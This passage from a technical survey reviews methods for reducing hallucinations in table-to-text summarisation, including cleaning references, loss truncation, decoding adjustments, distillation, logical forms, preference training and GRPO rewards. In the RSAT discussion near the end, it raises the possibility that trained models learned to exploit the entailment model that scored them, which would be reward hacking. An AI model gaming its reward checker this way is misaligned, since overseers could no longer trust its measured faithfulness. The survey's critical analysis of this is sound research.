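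People labelled 900 answers by the factual standard, and their labels were compared with the verdicts of seven language-model judges. Many of the automatic labels were too strict because the judges penalised true additions. Rewriting the prompt to ask about factual correctness instead of faithfulness improved agreement with people in most cases. A judge's prompt therefore has to specify which standard applies. For summaries of structured data, the faithfulness standard is usually the right one, and under it a checker does not have to decide whether an added detail, such as a sold-out crowd, is true.

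When truth matters, how hard a claim is to check depends on what other records exist. A newspaper report can confirm the attendance at a professional basketball game. But if a summary of a patient's record adds an allergy that no field mentions, the only way to check it may be to ask the patient.

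## Methods that reduce unsupported additions

Researchers have tried to reduce unsupported additions by changing the references, the training or the decoding. A newer approach replaces the references with summaries from a larger model. Any of these methods can also lower the number of additions just by making summaries shorter, so researchers also need to check for omissions.

### Cleaning the references

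The most direct remedy is to remove unsupported facts from the reference texts. ToTTo's annotators did this phrase by phrase, and Wang cleaned RotoWire to produce RotoWire-FG. Both efforts took a lot of manual work, which someone would have to repeat for each new kind of table.

Obaid ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*, used an entailment model instead of annotators. Their main dataset has 8,147 charts from the website Statista, each with its data and a summary. In a sample of 50 of these summaries, 20 contained information that was not in the chart.

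Researchers tested whether unsupported text in training summaries causes a model to hallucinate. They inserted sentences generated by the language model GPT-2 at random places in the summaries of Autochart, a dataset whose summaries contain no unsupported facts. T5 fine-tuned on the original dataset produced no hallucinations in 50 outputs. After fine-tuning on the altered version, it produced 27 extrinsic hallucinations. The inserted sentences were cruder than the background knowledge a reporter might add, and 43 of the 50 outputs were also repetitive. Still, the two training sets differed only in the inserted text, so this is better evidence of cause than a comparison between naturally clean and noisy examples.

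For the real charts, they fine-tuned T5 on the chart's title, axis labels and values. In 50 outputs they found no intrinsic hallucinations, but 18 outputs had extrinsic ones. They then filtered the references. The entailment model took the chart data as the premise and each sentence of the reference as the hypothesis, and they deleted every sentence that scored below a threshold. A second T5, trained on what remained, did much better:

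| Measure | Original references | Filtered references |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a hallucination, out of 50 | 18 | 4 |
| Outside information, as judged by survey participants | 38% | 17% |
| Values all from the chart, as judged by participants | 56% | 76% |
| Informativeness, out of 5 | 3.80 | 3.60 |
| BLEU | 33.9 | 34.2 |

The survey had 25 participants, and five of them rated each summary. BLEU scores barely changed, so a researcher who relied on them would have missed the improvement.

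The filter takes little compute, but in a check of 100 filtered summaries, it had handled 31 incorrectly, perhaps because the entailment model was trained on ordinary prose and not on chart data. Filtering also shortens the references, because it deletes sentences without replacing them. As a result, 28 per cent of the second model's summaries were a single sentence long.

Another weakness is that the filter keeps or removes whole sentences. If a reference reads "Northport beat Eastvale 102–96 before a sold-out crowd", the filter must either keep the unsupported detail about the crowd or lose the supported score. Because entailment models are poor at arithmetic, it may also delete supported sentences such as "Northport outscored Eastvale by 10 after half-time". The summariser would then train on fewer of the claims that are hardest for it.

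Sometimes it is easier to add the missing fact to the source. An earlier format for the same charts left out the title, and T5 trained on it often named the wrong subject. Restoring the title raised an automatic score for logical agreement with the reference from 5.5 to 24.8 out of 100.

### Ignoring the worst examples

A developer could also discard the noisy pairs and train on the rest. Filippova tried this with the cleanest fifth of WikiBio. Precision on the PARENT measure hardly changed (76.3, up from 75.9), but recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7 and BLEU from 41.0 to 31.9. Removing four-fifths of the data evidently harmed the model more than the noise did.

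Loss truncation, from Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, drops examples during training and needs no separate cleaning step. It relies on the fact that a model finds unsupported references hard to predict. Kang and Hashimoto sorted 300 news headlines by hand and found that 35 per cent contained facts missing from the text the model had to summarise. These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others. The method has three steps:

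1. Train the model on all the data in the usual way, so that it learns to write fluently and its losses become informative.
2. Keep a running record of the losses on the last 10,000 examples, and find the level that a chosen fraction c of them exceed.
3. Continue training, but set the loss to zero for any example above that level.

In the earlier venue example, 40 of every 100 references named the venue. If truncation dropped half of those references and no others, 20 of the remaining 80 would name it, and the model's probability of naming a venue would fall from 40 to 25 per cent. Truncation can also drop references that the data fully supports, because a high loss shows only that a reference is surprising. For example, it might drop an accurate report of a 71-point performance.

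Kang and Hashimoto also prove a guarantee. Let TV be the total variation distance between the model's texts and human ones, which is 0 if no classifier can tell them apart and 1 if a perfect classifier can. Then

TV² ≤ ½ KL + 2c + c²,

where KL measures how badly the model fits the examples that remain. TV can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once 2c + c² reaches 1, at a c of about 0.41. The headline experiment used a c of 0.6. Its results therefore have to stand without the theorem.

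Crowdworkers rated how much of the information in each headline came from the article. Headlines from the truncated model scored 3.79, those from an ordinary model with beam search 3.51, and the human-written ones 3.63. However, the truncated model generated many headlines for each article, and the researchers picked at random from the 10% with the lowest loss. They did not report factual ratings for truncation without this selection, or for an ordinary model with it, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from truncation.

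Truncation adds almost no computation to training, but there is limited evidence that it helps with structured data. On E2E, the restaurant dataset, BLEU rose from 0.64 to 0.72, but BLEU is a poor measure of unsupported additions. The main models tested were LSTMs, an older kind of network than the transformer. Dropping whole examples would also help little on RotoWire, because nearly every reference contains at least one unsupported fact.

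### Labelling the noise

Filippova's method keeps every training pair but tags each one by how much unsupported content it has. She gives each pair a hallucination score, divides the scores into five bands, and puts a tag for the band at the start of the source. The model learns that higher tags go with more unsupported facts in the reference. When it writes a new summary, it always gets the lowest tag, to keep unsupported facts to a minimum.

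The simplest score is the share of the reference's words that do not occur in the source. "Northport beat Eastvale 102–96" scores 0.20, because only "beat" is missing. Adding "before a sold-out crowd" raises the score to 0.56. Because this score penalises legitimate rewording, Filippova also tried one based on her two models. It counts the words that the model with the source predicts incorrectly and to which the model without the source assigns a higher probability. A reference that calls Ozren Nedoklan a footballer scores badly on word overlap, since his table has no occupation field. It scores zero on the two-model measure, because his clubs make the occupation easy to infer.

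People rated outputs for 200 WikiBio tables:

| Training | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Fields covered per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Tag from word overlap | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| Tag from two models | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |

The two-model tag raised the share of faithful sentences by 15 points without reducing the number of fields covered. Word overlap raised the share by 25 points but slightly reduced coverage. BLEU fell by about 5 points for both, as one would expect when a model stops adding facts the way its references do.

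The tag needs no change to the model's design, so it would be easy to use when fine-tuning a current model. But the experiment used a small LSTM without pretraining, and the tag might have less effect on patterns and facts that a model learned during pretraining.

One tag for a whole reference is a blunt label. Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, give the example of the cyclist Kian Emadi, whose reference reads "kian emadi (born 29 july 1992) is a british track cyclist". The table supports his name and occupation but not his birth date or nationality. They therefore label each word. A word that appears in a field scores 1. Any other important word gets

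((n − m) / (M − m))²,

where n is how often the word and the field occur together across the dataset, M is the highest such count for that field, and m is a threshold below which the score is 0. Averaging over each short statement gives all its words the same score, and words below a cut-off count as unsupported.

During training, the labels then set the weights of three parallel branches in the decoder, for content, hallucination and fluency. For a supported word, the content and fluency branches each have a weight of 0.5 and the hallucination branch has a weight of 0. For an unsupported word, the content and hallucination branches swap weights. The user sets the weights when generating text, and can switch the hallucination branch off.

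Rebuffel and colleagues report fewer hallucinations on WikiBio with no loss of fluency, and promising results on a deliberately noisy version of ToTTo. Their method can use the supported half of a sentence that a filter would delete. But it needs a special decoder, and they tested it on recurrent networks, so it is harder to apply to a pretrained transformer than a tag is. The scoring could also miss predictable additions. If an arena's name often appears alongside "Northport", the formula would score it as supported even though no field contains it.

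### Changing how the model chooses words

Confident decoding, which Tian and colleagues proposed in 2019, encourages the decoder to use the source for every word it writes. In Filippova's comparison on WikiBio, people rated 68 per cent of its sentences faithful, or 92 per cent including "mostly faithful" ones, the highest combined figure of any system she tested. It also covered the fewest fields, 4.1 per sentence compared with 4.5 for ordinary training. The method changes the training objective as well as decoding, so an existing model needs further training to use it.

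Context-aware decoding does work on an existing model. It runs the model twice for each word, once with the source and once without, and favours words that the source makes more likely. If z(w) is the model's score for word w before softmax, the new score is

(1 + α) × z(w | source) − α × z(w | no source),

where α sets the strength. In terms of probabilities, this makes each word's new probability proportional to p₁^(1+α) / p₀^α, where p₁ is its probability with the source and p₀ its probability without.

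Suppose the model has written "Northport beat Eastvale 102–96" and is choosing the next word. With α = 1, invented probabilities might change like this:

| Continuation | With the source | Without the source | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "before" (a sold-out crowd) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| "after" (trailing at half-time) | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| End of sentence | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

For "after", the calculation is 0.35² / 0.20 = 0.61, or 54 per cent of the total of 1.14 for all three. With greedy decoding, the summary would now mention the half-time score instead of the crowd.

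Context-aware decoding helps here because the source makes a different continuation more likely, but it has little effect when the source has no bearing on the choice. Once the text reads "before a crowd of", each attendance figure is about as likely with the source (p₁) as without it (p₀), so the formula leaves its probability almost unchanged and the model still invents a figure. The method can steer a summary away from a topic that the data do not cover, but it cannot stop the model from inventing a detail once it has started on that topic.

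*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, April 2026) uses a simpler method, which adds a bonus δ to the score of every token that occurs in the source. A bonus of 1 multiplies a token's odds relative to any token without a bonus by about 2.7. One variant increases the bonus when the source changes the model's predictions more, and another gives a larger bonus to tokens that seem relevant to the current sentence.

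The tests covered news summarisation and question answering with Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. On one set of news summaries, Llama 3 scored 66.9 with boosting and 45.8 with context-aware decoding on an automatic measure of factual consistency. Three annotators also rated the outputs for faithfulness on a five-point scale, giving boosting 4.31 and context-aware decoding 3.82, with similar fluency. The researchers estimate that adjusting the scores adds less than 0.01 per cent to the computation for each word.

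The main results compare boosting only with other special decoding methods, so they do not show how much it improves on ordinary decoding. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and none of the tests used tables. In the Northport example, boosting would favour the team names and scores over "sold-out", as intended. However, it would also favour every number in the source equally, whatever it refers to, and would not boost "trailed" or the correct margin of 10. Boosting needs the model's internal scores, so users of most commercial models cannot apply it.

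### Learning from a larger model's summaries

Song and colleagues tested a different remedy, distillation, on the five kinds of data in QUINTD-1, which have no references. Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. The teacher was the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, fine-tuned on WebNLG, whose references closely follow their sources. It then summarised the QUINTD-1 data, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 learned from those summaries.

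The researchers had only 100 real inputs of each kind, so they made more. A hockey record has eight blocks of fields, which gives 255 non-empty subsets, and the teacher model described every one. The researchers also swapped values between records and altered some numbers in the health charts. The final training sets ranged from 2,000 examples for health charts to about 65,000 for Wikidata.

The partial records may be especially useful for reducing unsupported additions. When a record lacks the period scores, a faithful teacher model leaves them out, so the student model trains on many examples in which the summary omits what the record lacks. Ordinary datasets often train models to state such missing details anyway.

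GPT-5.1 counted the errors per output, averaged here over the five domains:

| Model | Not checkable | Incorrect | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, prompted | 0.53 | 1.54 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, fine-tuned on WebNLG | 0.70 | 3.51 | 4.66 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, distilled from the prompted 32B model | 0.32 | 0.66 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, distilled from the WebNLG-trained 32B model | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
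| Qwen3 32B, prompted | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3 32B, fine-tuned on WebNLG | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.68 |

Uncheckable claims fell from 0.53 per output to 0.05, a lower rate than in any of the large models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second judge, the rates were lower overall but showed a similar drop, from 0.25 to 0.02. The method also worked on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, where GPT-5.1's count fell from 1.13 to 0.14.

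The student models seem to have learned from their teachers how often to add uncheckable claims. A teacher that made 0.35 such claims per output produced a student that made 0.32, and a teacher that made 0.08 produced one that made 0.05. This fits the account that models learn to make additions from their references. However, both students made more contradictions than their teachers did, presumably because reading a long record correctly takes ability that a small model cannot get from good examples alone.

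The best student made 0.90 incorrect statements per output, according to the paper's results table. The paper's discussion gives 1.13, which is the figure for another version. Most of the best student's errors were in weather forecasts, where it averaged 3.99 incorrect statements per output. Across the other four domains it averaged 0.13, the same as its teacher.

Ordinary fine-tuning on WebNLG raised the small model's errors per weather forecast from 6.10 to 16.66. Contradictions accounted for 13.49 of these, and uncheckable claims rose from 0.50 to 2.42. The average forecast also grew from 126 tokens to 767, so errors per token fell by more than half. WebNLG's references express every fact in a short input, so a model trained on them may tend to include every fact even when the input is thousands of tokens of weather data.

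The size of that increase is uncertain. Gemini counted a smaller rise, from 7.19 to 10.83. When three of the researchers marked 12 forecasts from each model, they found slightly fewer errors after fine-tuning (3.42 per forecast) than before (3.89). Twelve forecasts per model are too few to overturn the larger test, especially when their lengths vary so much, but the researchers' counts clearly disagree with the judges'.

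Across the whole human-marked sample, the selected distilled student models averaged 0.77 errors per output, about the same as the teachers' 0.79 and well below the untrained small model's 1.98.

More real data partly substituted for the artificial records. With 500 real inputs per domain and no altered ones, uncheckable claims fell to 0.14 per output, compared with 0.32 for 100 real inputs and 0.05 for the mixed set. Total errors were slightly lower with the 500 real inputs (1.07) than with the mixed set (1.17), because the mixed set did worse on weather.

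The teacher takes most of the computing time. Fine-tuning it took about 20 hours on one graphics card, and generating the training summaries took up to 12 hours per domain. Training a student took little more than an hour, and the student can then summarise 100 inputs in under five minutes.

The teacher's fine-tuning data also matters. Song and colleagues fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model on KELM-Q1, a set of automatically built references, and it averaged 2.00 errors per output, compared with 0.61 after fine-tuning on WebNLG. KELM-Q1 is also less than half the size of WebNLG, so noise in its references may not explain the whole difference, but the result is some evidence that clean references still matter for a model from 2025.

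### Fewer additions by saying less

Counting errors per output favours short summaries. The judges in the distillation experiment were also told not to treat omissions as errors, so an empty summary would have scored perfectly.

Song and colleagues fine-tuned a third copy of the large model on E2E, whose restaurant descriptions are short and simple. On phone specifications, it made fewer errors than the copy trained on WebNLG (0.39 per output compared with 0.65), but it left out much more. GPT-5.1 rated its coverage of the important content at 2.43 out of 5, compared with 3.23. On hockey games, it made no errors, but coverage fell from 3.99 to 2.56.

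They ran the same check on the distilled models:

| Domain | Small model, prompted | Small model, fine-tuned on WebNLG | Selected student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata facts | 4.61 | 4.56 | 4.66 | 4.61 |
| Ice hockey games | 3.82 | 3.42 | 3.97 | 3.99 |
| Phone specifications | 3.20 | 3.00 | 3.85 | 3.84 |
| Health charts | 2.93 | 2.52 | 2.94 | 3.41 |
| Weather forecasts | 2.78 | 2.20 | 2.57 | 2.76 |
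| **Average** | **3.47** | **3.14** | **3.60** | **3.72** |

On average the students covered slightly more than the untrained model, so shorter content does not explain their lower error counts. The exception is weather, where coverage fell from 2.78 to 2.57. The table also shows that the very long forecasts from ordinary fine-tuning covered less of what mattered.

However, the check did not cover the model with 0.05 uncheckable claims. Song and colleagues chose the best student for each domain, and for phones and weather they chose versions trained differently from that model. The five selected students average about 0.17 uncheckable claims per output. The coverage scores support this figure, which is still about two-thirds lower than 0.53. The 0.05 model's weather forecasts averaged only 88 tokens, about half the length of the selected version's, so some of its advantage there may come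 from writing less.

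## Methods that reduce contradictions

Training on clean references teaches a model what to leave out, but it doesn't help with arithmetic, such as adding 28 and 22. Song and colleagues' best student model rarely added facts that weren't in the weather data, but it still often contradicted the data. Most methods for reducing contradictions either give the model less to work out or check what it has worked out.

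### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

Ordinary code can calculate totals, differences and rankings before the model sees the data. For the Northport game, a few lines of code could add these fields to the source:

```
"derived": {
  "half_time_score": {"Northport": 50, "Eastvale": 54},
  "second_half_score": {"Northport": 52, "Eastvale": 42},
  "second_half_margin": {"Northport": 10}}
```

The model now needs three steps (two lookups and a comparison) instead of seven to state who led at half-time. If each step still succeeds 98 per cent of the time, the chance of a correct claim rises from 87 to 94 per cent. For a report with five such claims, the chance that all five are correct rises from 49 to 74 per cent. Adding a field that names the half-time leader would reduce the task to a single lookup.

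The extra fields also make the summary easier to check. A detector that searches the source for each number would now find the 10-point margin, which it previously marked as an error.

The program can be wrong. If it calculates the second-half score by subtracting the half-time score from the final score, it will include any overtime points, and every summary of an overtime game may repeat the mistake. But a developer can test the code on a few games with known answers and correct it once, which is much harder to do with a model's arithmetic.

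Choosing what to calculate is harder. Four quarters contain ten unbroken stretches of play, from a single quarter to the whole game, and each has a score for both teams. Adding all these scores to the source would lengthen it, and Wolff and Hulsebos found that small models look up values less reliably in long tables. The model can also choose a less important fact from a correct list, such as "Northport won the fourth quarter by 5" instead of the fact that they came from behind.

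A model with access to a code sandbox can choose what to calculate. This avoids the long list, but the model then has to select the right rows, which was a common failure in Shi and colleagues' tests. Alternatively, the model can write a reference to a field instead of a number, and a program can fill in the value. This prevents miscopied digits, though the model can still refer to the wrong field. Jobanputra and Demberg (2025), in *Team SaarLST at the GEM'24 D2T Task*, report a substantial drop in hallucination from symbolic retrieval, a related idea.

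### Repairing the input

Some tables are hard to read correctly however good the model's arithmetic is. Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2024), in *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output*, tested whether repairing such tables reduces errors. They fine-tuned T5-base and T5-large on ToTTo and had each model describe 754 tables about politics. T5-base made factual errors in 124 descriptions and T5-large in 86. The researchers traced these 210 cases to problems in the input and corrected the tables by hand:

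| Problem | Correction |
|---|---|
| One cell holds several candidates, parties and vote shares | Give each candidate a row and each kind of value a column |
| The source lacks a necessary cell | Add the cell from the full table |
| A header is only a symbol, such as "±" | Write out its meaning |
| The table is very long | Cut it to at most 20 rows and 10 columns |
| The source lists several politicians without all their votes or parties | Fill in the missing values |
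| Election results are written as sentences | Split up the other cells; the sentences mostly had to stay |

In one source, the cells about a Minnesota ballot measure gave two percentages, 53.84 and 46.16, without labelling which choice each belonged to. T5-base generated the incorrect summary that voters had approved the measure with 53.84 per cent, on a turnout of 46.16 per cent. With the "Yes" and "No" cells added, it generated the correct result, that the measure had been defeated.

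Across the 210 cases, the corrections cut T5-base's errors from 134 to 51 and T5-large's from 95 to 41. The next table covers the 40 difficult cases that the researchers also gave to two prompted Llama 2 models:

| Model | Errors before | Errors after | Reduction | Additions, before and after | Outputs with omissions but no errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 48 | 26 | 46% | 0, 0 | 0, 6 |
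| T5-large | 36 | 17 | 53% | 0, 0 | 3, 8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50 | 24 | 52% | 5, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 45 | 11 | 76% | 7, 5 | 4, 8 |

The additions column counts words that diverge from the input. Sundararajan and colleagues class these as extrinsic hallucinations and all other errors as intrinsic. Across the four models, additions fell only from 12 to 10, while all other errors fell from 167 to 68. A clearer table evidently helps a model read the data but doesn't stop it from adding to them, even when the prompt forbids additions.

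Omissions became more common because some outputs that had contained an error now left out part of the input instead. But the number of outputs with no fault rose from 10 to 68 out of 160.

Some repairs helped the fine-tuned models less than the prompted ones. Writing out the meaning of "±" corrected both Llama models but neither T5 model. Adding a precomputed field for a minister's total time in office, which should have shown whether the minister had served the shortest or longest time in the post, had the same result. Sundararajan and colleagues also customised the Llama prompts in that case, so the added field may not account for all of the improvement. They suspect that the T5 models were following patterns from fine-tuning, since the training tables still had the old faults. Anyone who adds derived fields or changes headers should probably make the same changes to the training data.

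These reductions may be larger than repair would achieve in general, because the researchers selected cases in which a model had already failed. They also didn't test harmless changes to the same tables, which might also have removed some errors. The repairs were manual, although a script could make some of them, such as splitting cells with a regular format.

### Plans and logical forms

A content plan lists the facts that a text will express, in order, before the model writes any prose. A logical form is a plan for one claim that also specifies the calculation. For "Northport trailed at half-time", with the half-time scores in the table, it might be:

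```
less { hop { filter_eq { all_rows ; team ; Northport } ; half_time } ;
       hop { filter_eq { all_rows ; team ; Eastvale } ; half_time } } = true
```

Here `filter_eq` selects the rows for one team, `hop` reads a value from the selected row, and `less` compares the two values. Writing this first avoids having to choose "led" or "trailed" before doing the comparison.

In *LogToP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) prompted models to write such a form, which they call a logic tree, before each sentence. The prompt included the table, the important cells, the type of claim wanted (such as a count or a comparison) and five worked examples. They also fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 74,000 examples of table tasks, half of which were descriptions that need reasoning.

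Two automatic measures estimated how many sentences were true. One translates the sentence into a logical form and runs it on the table, and the other uses an entailment model. These are the scores on Logic2Text, a set of table descriptions paired with logical forms:

| Model | Run on the table: direct | With a tree | Entailment: direct | With a tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 44.5 | 80.7 | 79.4 |
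| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 47.1 | 51.8 | 84.1 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.9 | 52.7 | 85.7 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.8 | 54.6 | 90.4 | 94.3 |

Planning with the tree helped the larger models and the fine-tuned 8B model, but made the ordinary 8B model slightly worse, probably because its trees were usually wrong. In a human check of 50 examples, it wrote the right tree 10 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent after fine-tuning.

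The two measures differ so much that neither gives a reliable rate of true sentences. The human check does not give one either, because raters accepted a sentence only if it meant the same as the reference, so a true sentence about something else would have counted as a failure. By that standard, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 26 to 42 per cent with the tree.

LogToP uses the tree only to guide the wording. A natural next step would be to run the tree against the table, so that a program could reject false comparisons. This check would still miss cases where the tree was valid but the sentence generated from it made a different claim.

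### Training on reasoning traces

A reasoning trace does the same job as a logical form but is written in ordinary language, such as "select Northport's first two quarters, add them, do the same for Eastvale, and compare the totals". On SciGen's scientific tables, where more training data had not been enough, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Distillation of Table-based Reasoning Ability from LLMs*, added reasoning traces to the training examples.

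They had GPT-3.5 write two traces, each with a short description, for every SciGen table they used. GPT-3.5 then checked its own descriptions against the tables, which left 16,858 examples for fine-tuning T5 and Flan-T5. A classifier trained to verify claims about tables, itself about 84 per cent accurate, scored the results:

| Model | Fine-tuned on human references | Fine-tuned with traces |
|---|---|---|
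| T5-base | 53.8 | 82.3 |
| T5-large | 56.3 | 82.0 |
| Flan-T5-base | 55.4 | 82.8 |
| Flan-T5-large | 58.3 | 82.5 |

GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when it reasoned first and 70.5 when it did not, so the small models came close to their teacher. However, the training input includes the reasoning trace along with the table, and the loss covers only the description, so the small model learns to turn reasoning into prose rather than to reason. Yang and colleagues also generated traces for the test tables, so much of the gain probably comes from GPT-3.5's reasoning at run time.

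The descriptions also became less like the human ones. METEOR, which measures overlap with the reference, fell from 0.18 to 0.07 for T5-large. Human descriptions in SciGen are more than 100 words long, while the distilled example that Yang and colleagues give is a single comparison, so some of the improvement may come from making simpler claims.

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Knowledge Filter for Logical Table-to-Text Generation*, trained a small model to generate reasoning traces. They started from LogicNLG, with a machine-written trace for each reference sentence, and removed traces that did not lead to that sentence. GPT-4o labelled a quarter of the traces by majority vote over three answers, and a BART classifier trained on those labels classified the rest. They then trained one BART model to write a trace from the table and a second to write the sentence from the table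 and the trace.

Filtering gave a small improvement over training on all the traces. The share of sentences marked true by a program run on the table rose from 59.6 to 61.0 per cent, and the entailment measure rose from 88.1 to 88.8. In one example from Bai and colleagues, the reference for a skating table states that Pierre Lamine scored 0.16 points more than Shinji Someya, while their model wrote that Mark Cockerell had the most points. Both statements are correct, so overlap with the reference is a poor guide to accuracy here too.

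### Preference training

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model only good examples. Preference training also shows it bad ones and rewards it for telling them apart. Finding realistic bad examples is the difficult part, and Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, generate them automatically:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on half of the training pairs.
2. For each source in the other half, generate a corrupted text. At each token, use the fine-tuned model with probability 1 − α, and the original pretrained model, without the source, with probability α.
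3. Train the fine-tuned model to prefer the reference to the corrupted text.

For the Northport game, step 2 might produce "Northport beat Eastvale 102–98 in front of a record crowd", which has one error of each kind. The loss in step 3 is

L = −log σ(β log [p(y⁺ | s) / p₀(y⁺ | s)] − β log [p(y⁻ | s) / p₀(y⁻ | s)]),

where s is the source, y⁺ the reference, y⁻ the corrupted text, p₀ the model before this step and p the model during it. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. At the start p equals p₀, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the reference by 2 and lowers that of the corrupted text by 8. The expression inside σ is then 1, and the loss falls to 0.31.

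When there is little corruption (a low α), the two texts are so similar that training makes both less likely, and the model starts to repeat itself. When there is a lot (a high α), the texts are so easy to tell apart that the model learns almost nothing. Values of α between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best.

Duong and colleagues compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning on the full training set. Their main measure for tables is the lowest entailment probability from Dušek and Kasner's two-way check. For Llama 2 7B, it rose from 46.4 to 51.9 on ToTTo and from 79.4 to 83.4 on WebNLG. Context-aware decoding scored 46.3 on ToTTo, no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. One score fell, from 93.4 to 91.6 for Llama 2 13B on E2E.

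That measure also penalises omissions, so an increase doesn't prove that hallucinations fell. The human evaluation is more direct, because five people compared 125 pairs of ToTTo descriptions for faithfulness alone. They were told to mark down even true additions. They preferred the preference-trained model in 40 per cent of pairs and the ordinary one in 15 per cent, and called the rest ties.

The experiment doesn't separate contradictions from additions. The corrupted texts contain both, so the training could reduce both. But the method always treats the reference as the better text, so if the reference mentions a sold-out crowd that isn't in the source, the model learns to prefer that addition too.

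### Rewards computed from the source

Reinforcement learning can train a model without reference summaries. The model generates several summaries of one source, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used version, each summary's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

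Suppose a model writes eight summaries of the Northport game. Two correctly state that Northport trailed at half-time and get a reward of 1, and six state that they led and get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct summaries have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight were wrong, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the game. The method can make a correct calculation more frequent, but only if the model already gets it right sometimes.

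Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *RSAT*, used GRPO to train six Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The task was answering questions and checking claims about tables. The models first learned from 900 examples by Claude Opus 4.5 to write their reasoning in steps and cite the cells behind each step by row and column. The researchers then trained them on 500 questions with the reward

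R = answer + 0.3 × valid citations + 0.5 × faithfulness + 0.2 × brevity of citation,

minus 1 if the output was not valid JSON. The answer term is word overlap with the correct answer. For faithfulness, an entailment model estimates whether the cited cells support each step, and a step with no citation scores 0.

| Average over six models | After learning the format | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.22 | 0.83 |
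| Word overlap with the correct answer | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The improvement in the first row looks very large, but the same entailment model supplied both the reward and the score, so the trained models may partly have learned to write steps that it scores highly. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy reply that faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.03 when they removed that part of the reward. This doesn't rule out the problem, because a model that had learned to exploit the entailment model would also stop doing so without the reward. The improvement in the answers is much smaller, but it is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the entailment model.

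The classifier's evidence contains the cited cells' values but not their headers. With only "18" and "5", there is no way to tell wins from losses, so a step that swapped them could score well. A program that compared each number with its field would be a stricter check.

*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) found that rewarding only correct short answers led models to copy phrases from the source and lose the ability to write long responses. The solution was to have the model write both a long response and a short answer, and to reward the long response if it led to the correct short answer. For a game summary, the equivalent would be to reward a text from which a reader can correctly answer "Who led at half-time?" Such a reward would check only the facts covered by the chosen questions, so it would not penalise an invented detail about the crowd if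 no question asked about it.

### What a reward can check

A program can verify names, numbers, dates and any comparison it can recalculate. For example, it can check that Northport scored 102, that 50 is less than 54, and that every player in the summary is in the data. It cannot easily check what a reader will infer, so the misleading sentences about Isaiah Thomas would pass. Words such as "dominant" and "despite" are hard to check for the same reason.

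Emphasis is just as hard to score. A reward for accuracy alone is highest for a summary that states the final score and stops. Developers can give a point for each correct claim and subtract λ points for each wrong one. If the model has a probability p of getting a claim right, including it pays on average when

p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ).

With λ = 2, the threshold is 67 per cent, so the summary should include the half-time claim, which has an 87 per cent chance of being correct, but not a claim with a 50 per cent chance. With λ = 9, the threshold is 90 per cent, and the half-time claim should be left out unless a program has supplied the half-time scores and raised its chance to 94 per cent. The formula gives every correct claim the same value, whether it reports the third-quarter score or the result, so someone still has to decide which facts matter.

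### Checking and revising

The same checks can run after the model has written its summary. A system splits the text into claims, tests each one, and deletes, corrects or rewrites those that fail.

Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, measured how well the testing step works when a model writes the code for it. GPT-5.5 created 100 tables of 15 rows, on topics such as patients and employees. Four open models each wrote 20 statements per table using words such as "all", "most" and "no", and then wrote a Python function to test each statement. They saw the column names but not the values when writing the code, so they couldn't tailor it to a particular answer. People also judged the statements for 30 tables per model:

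| Model | True statements, by the code | True statements, by people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 56.3% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.3% | 75.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 89.0% | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3% | 96.5% | 97.5% |

At least 96 per cent of each model's statements referred only to things in the table, so nearly all of the false ones were contradictions.

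The experiment checked statements without deleting any, but the effect of deletion can be calculated from its figures. The people found about 477 of the 2,400 statements false. The code wrongly accepted 39 of those and wrongly rejected 172 true statements. Deleting every statement the code rejected would have cut the share of false statements from 20 to 2 per cent, but also removed 9 per cent of the true ones.

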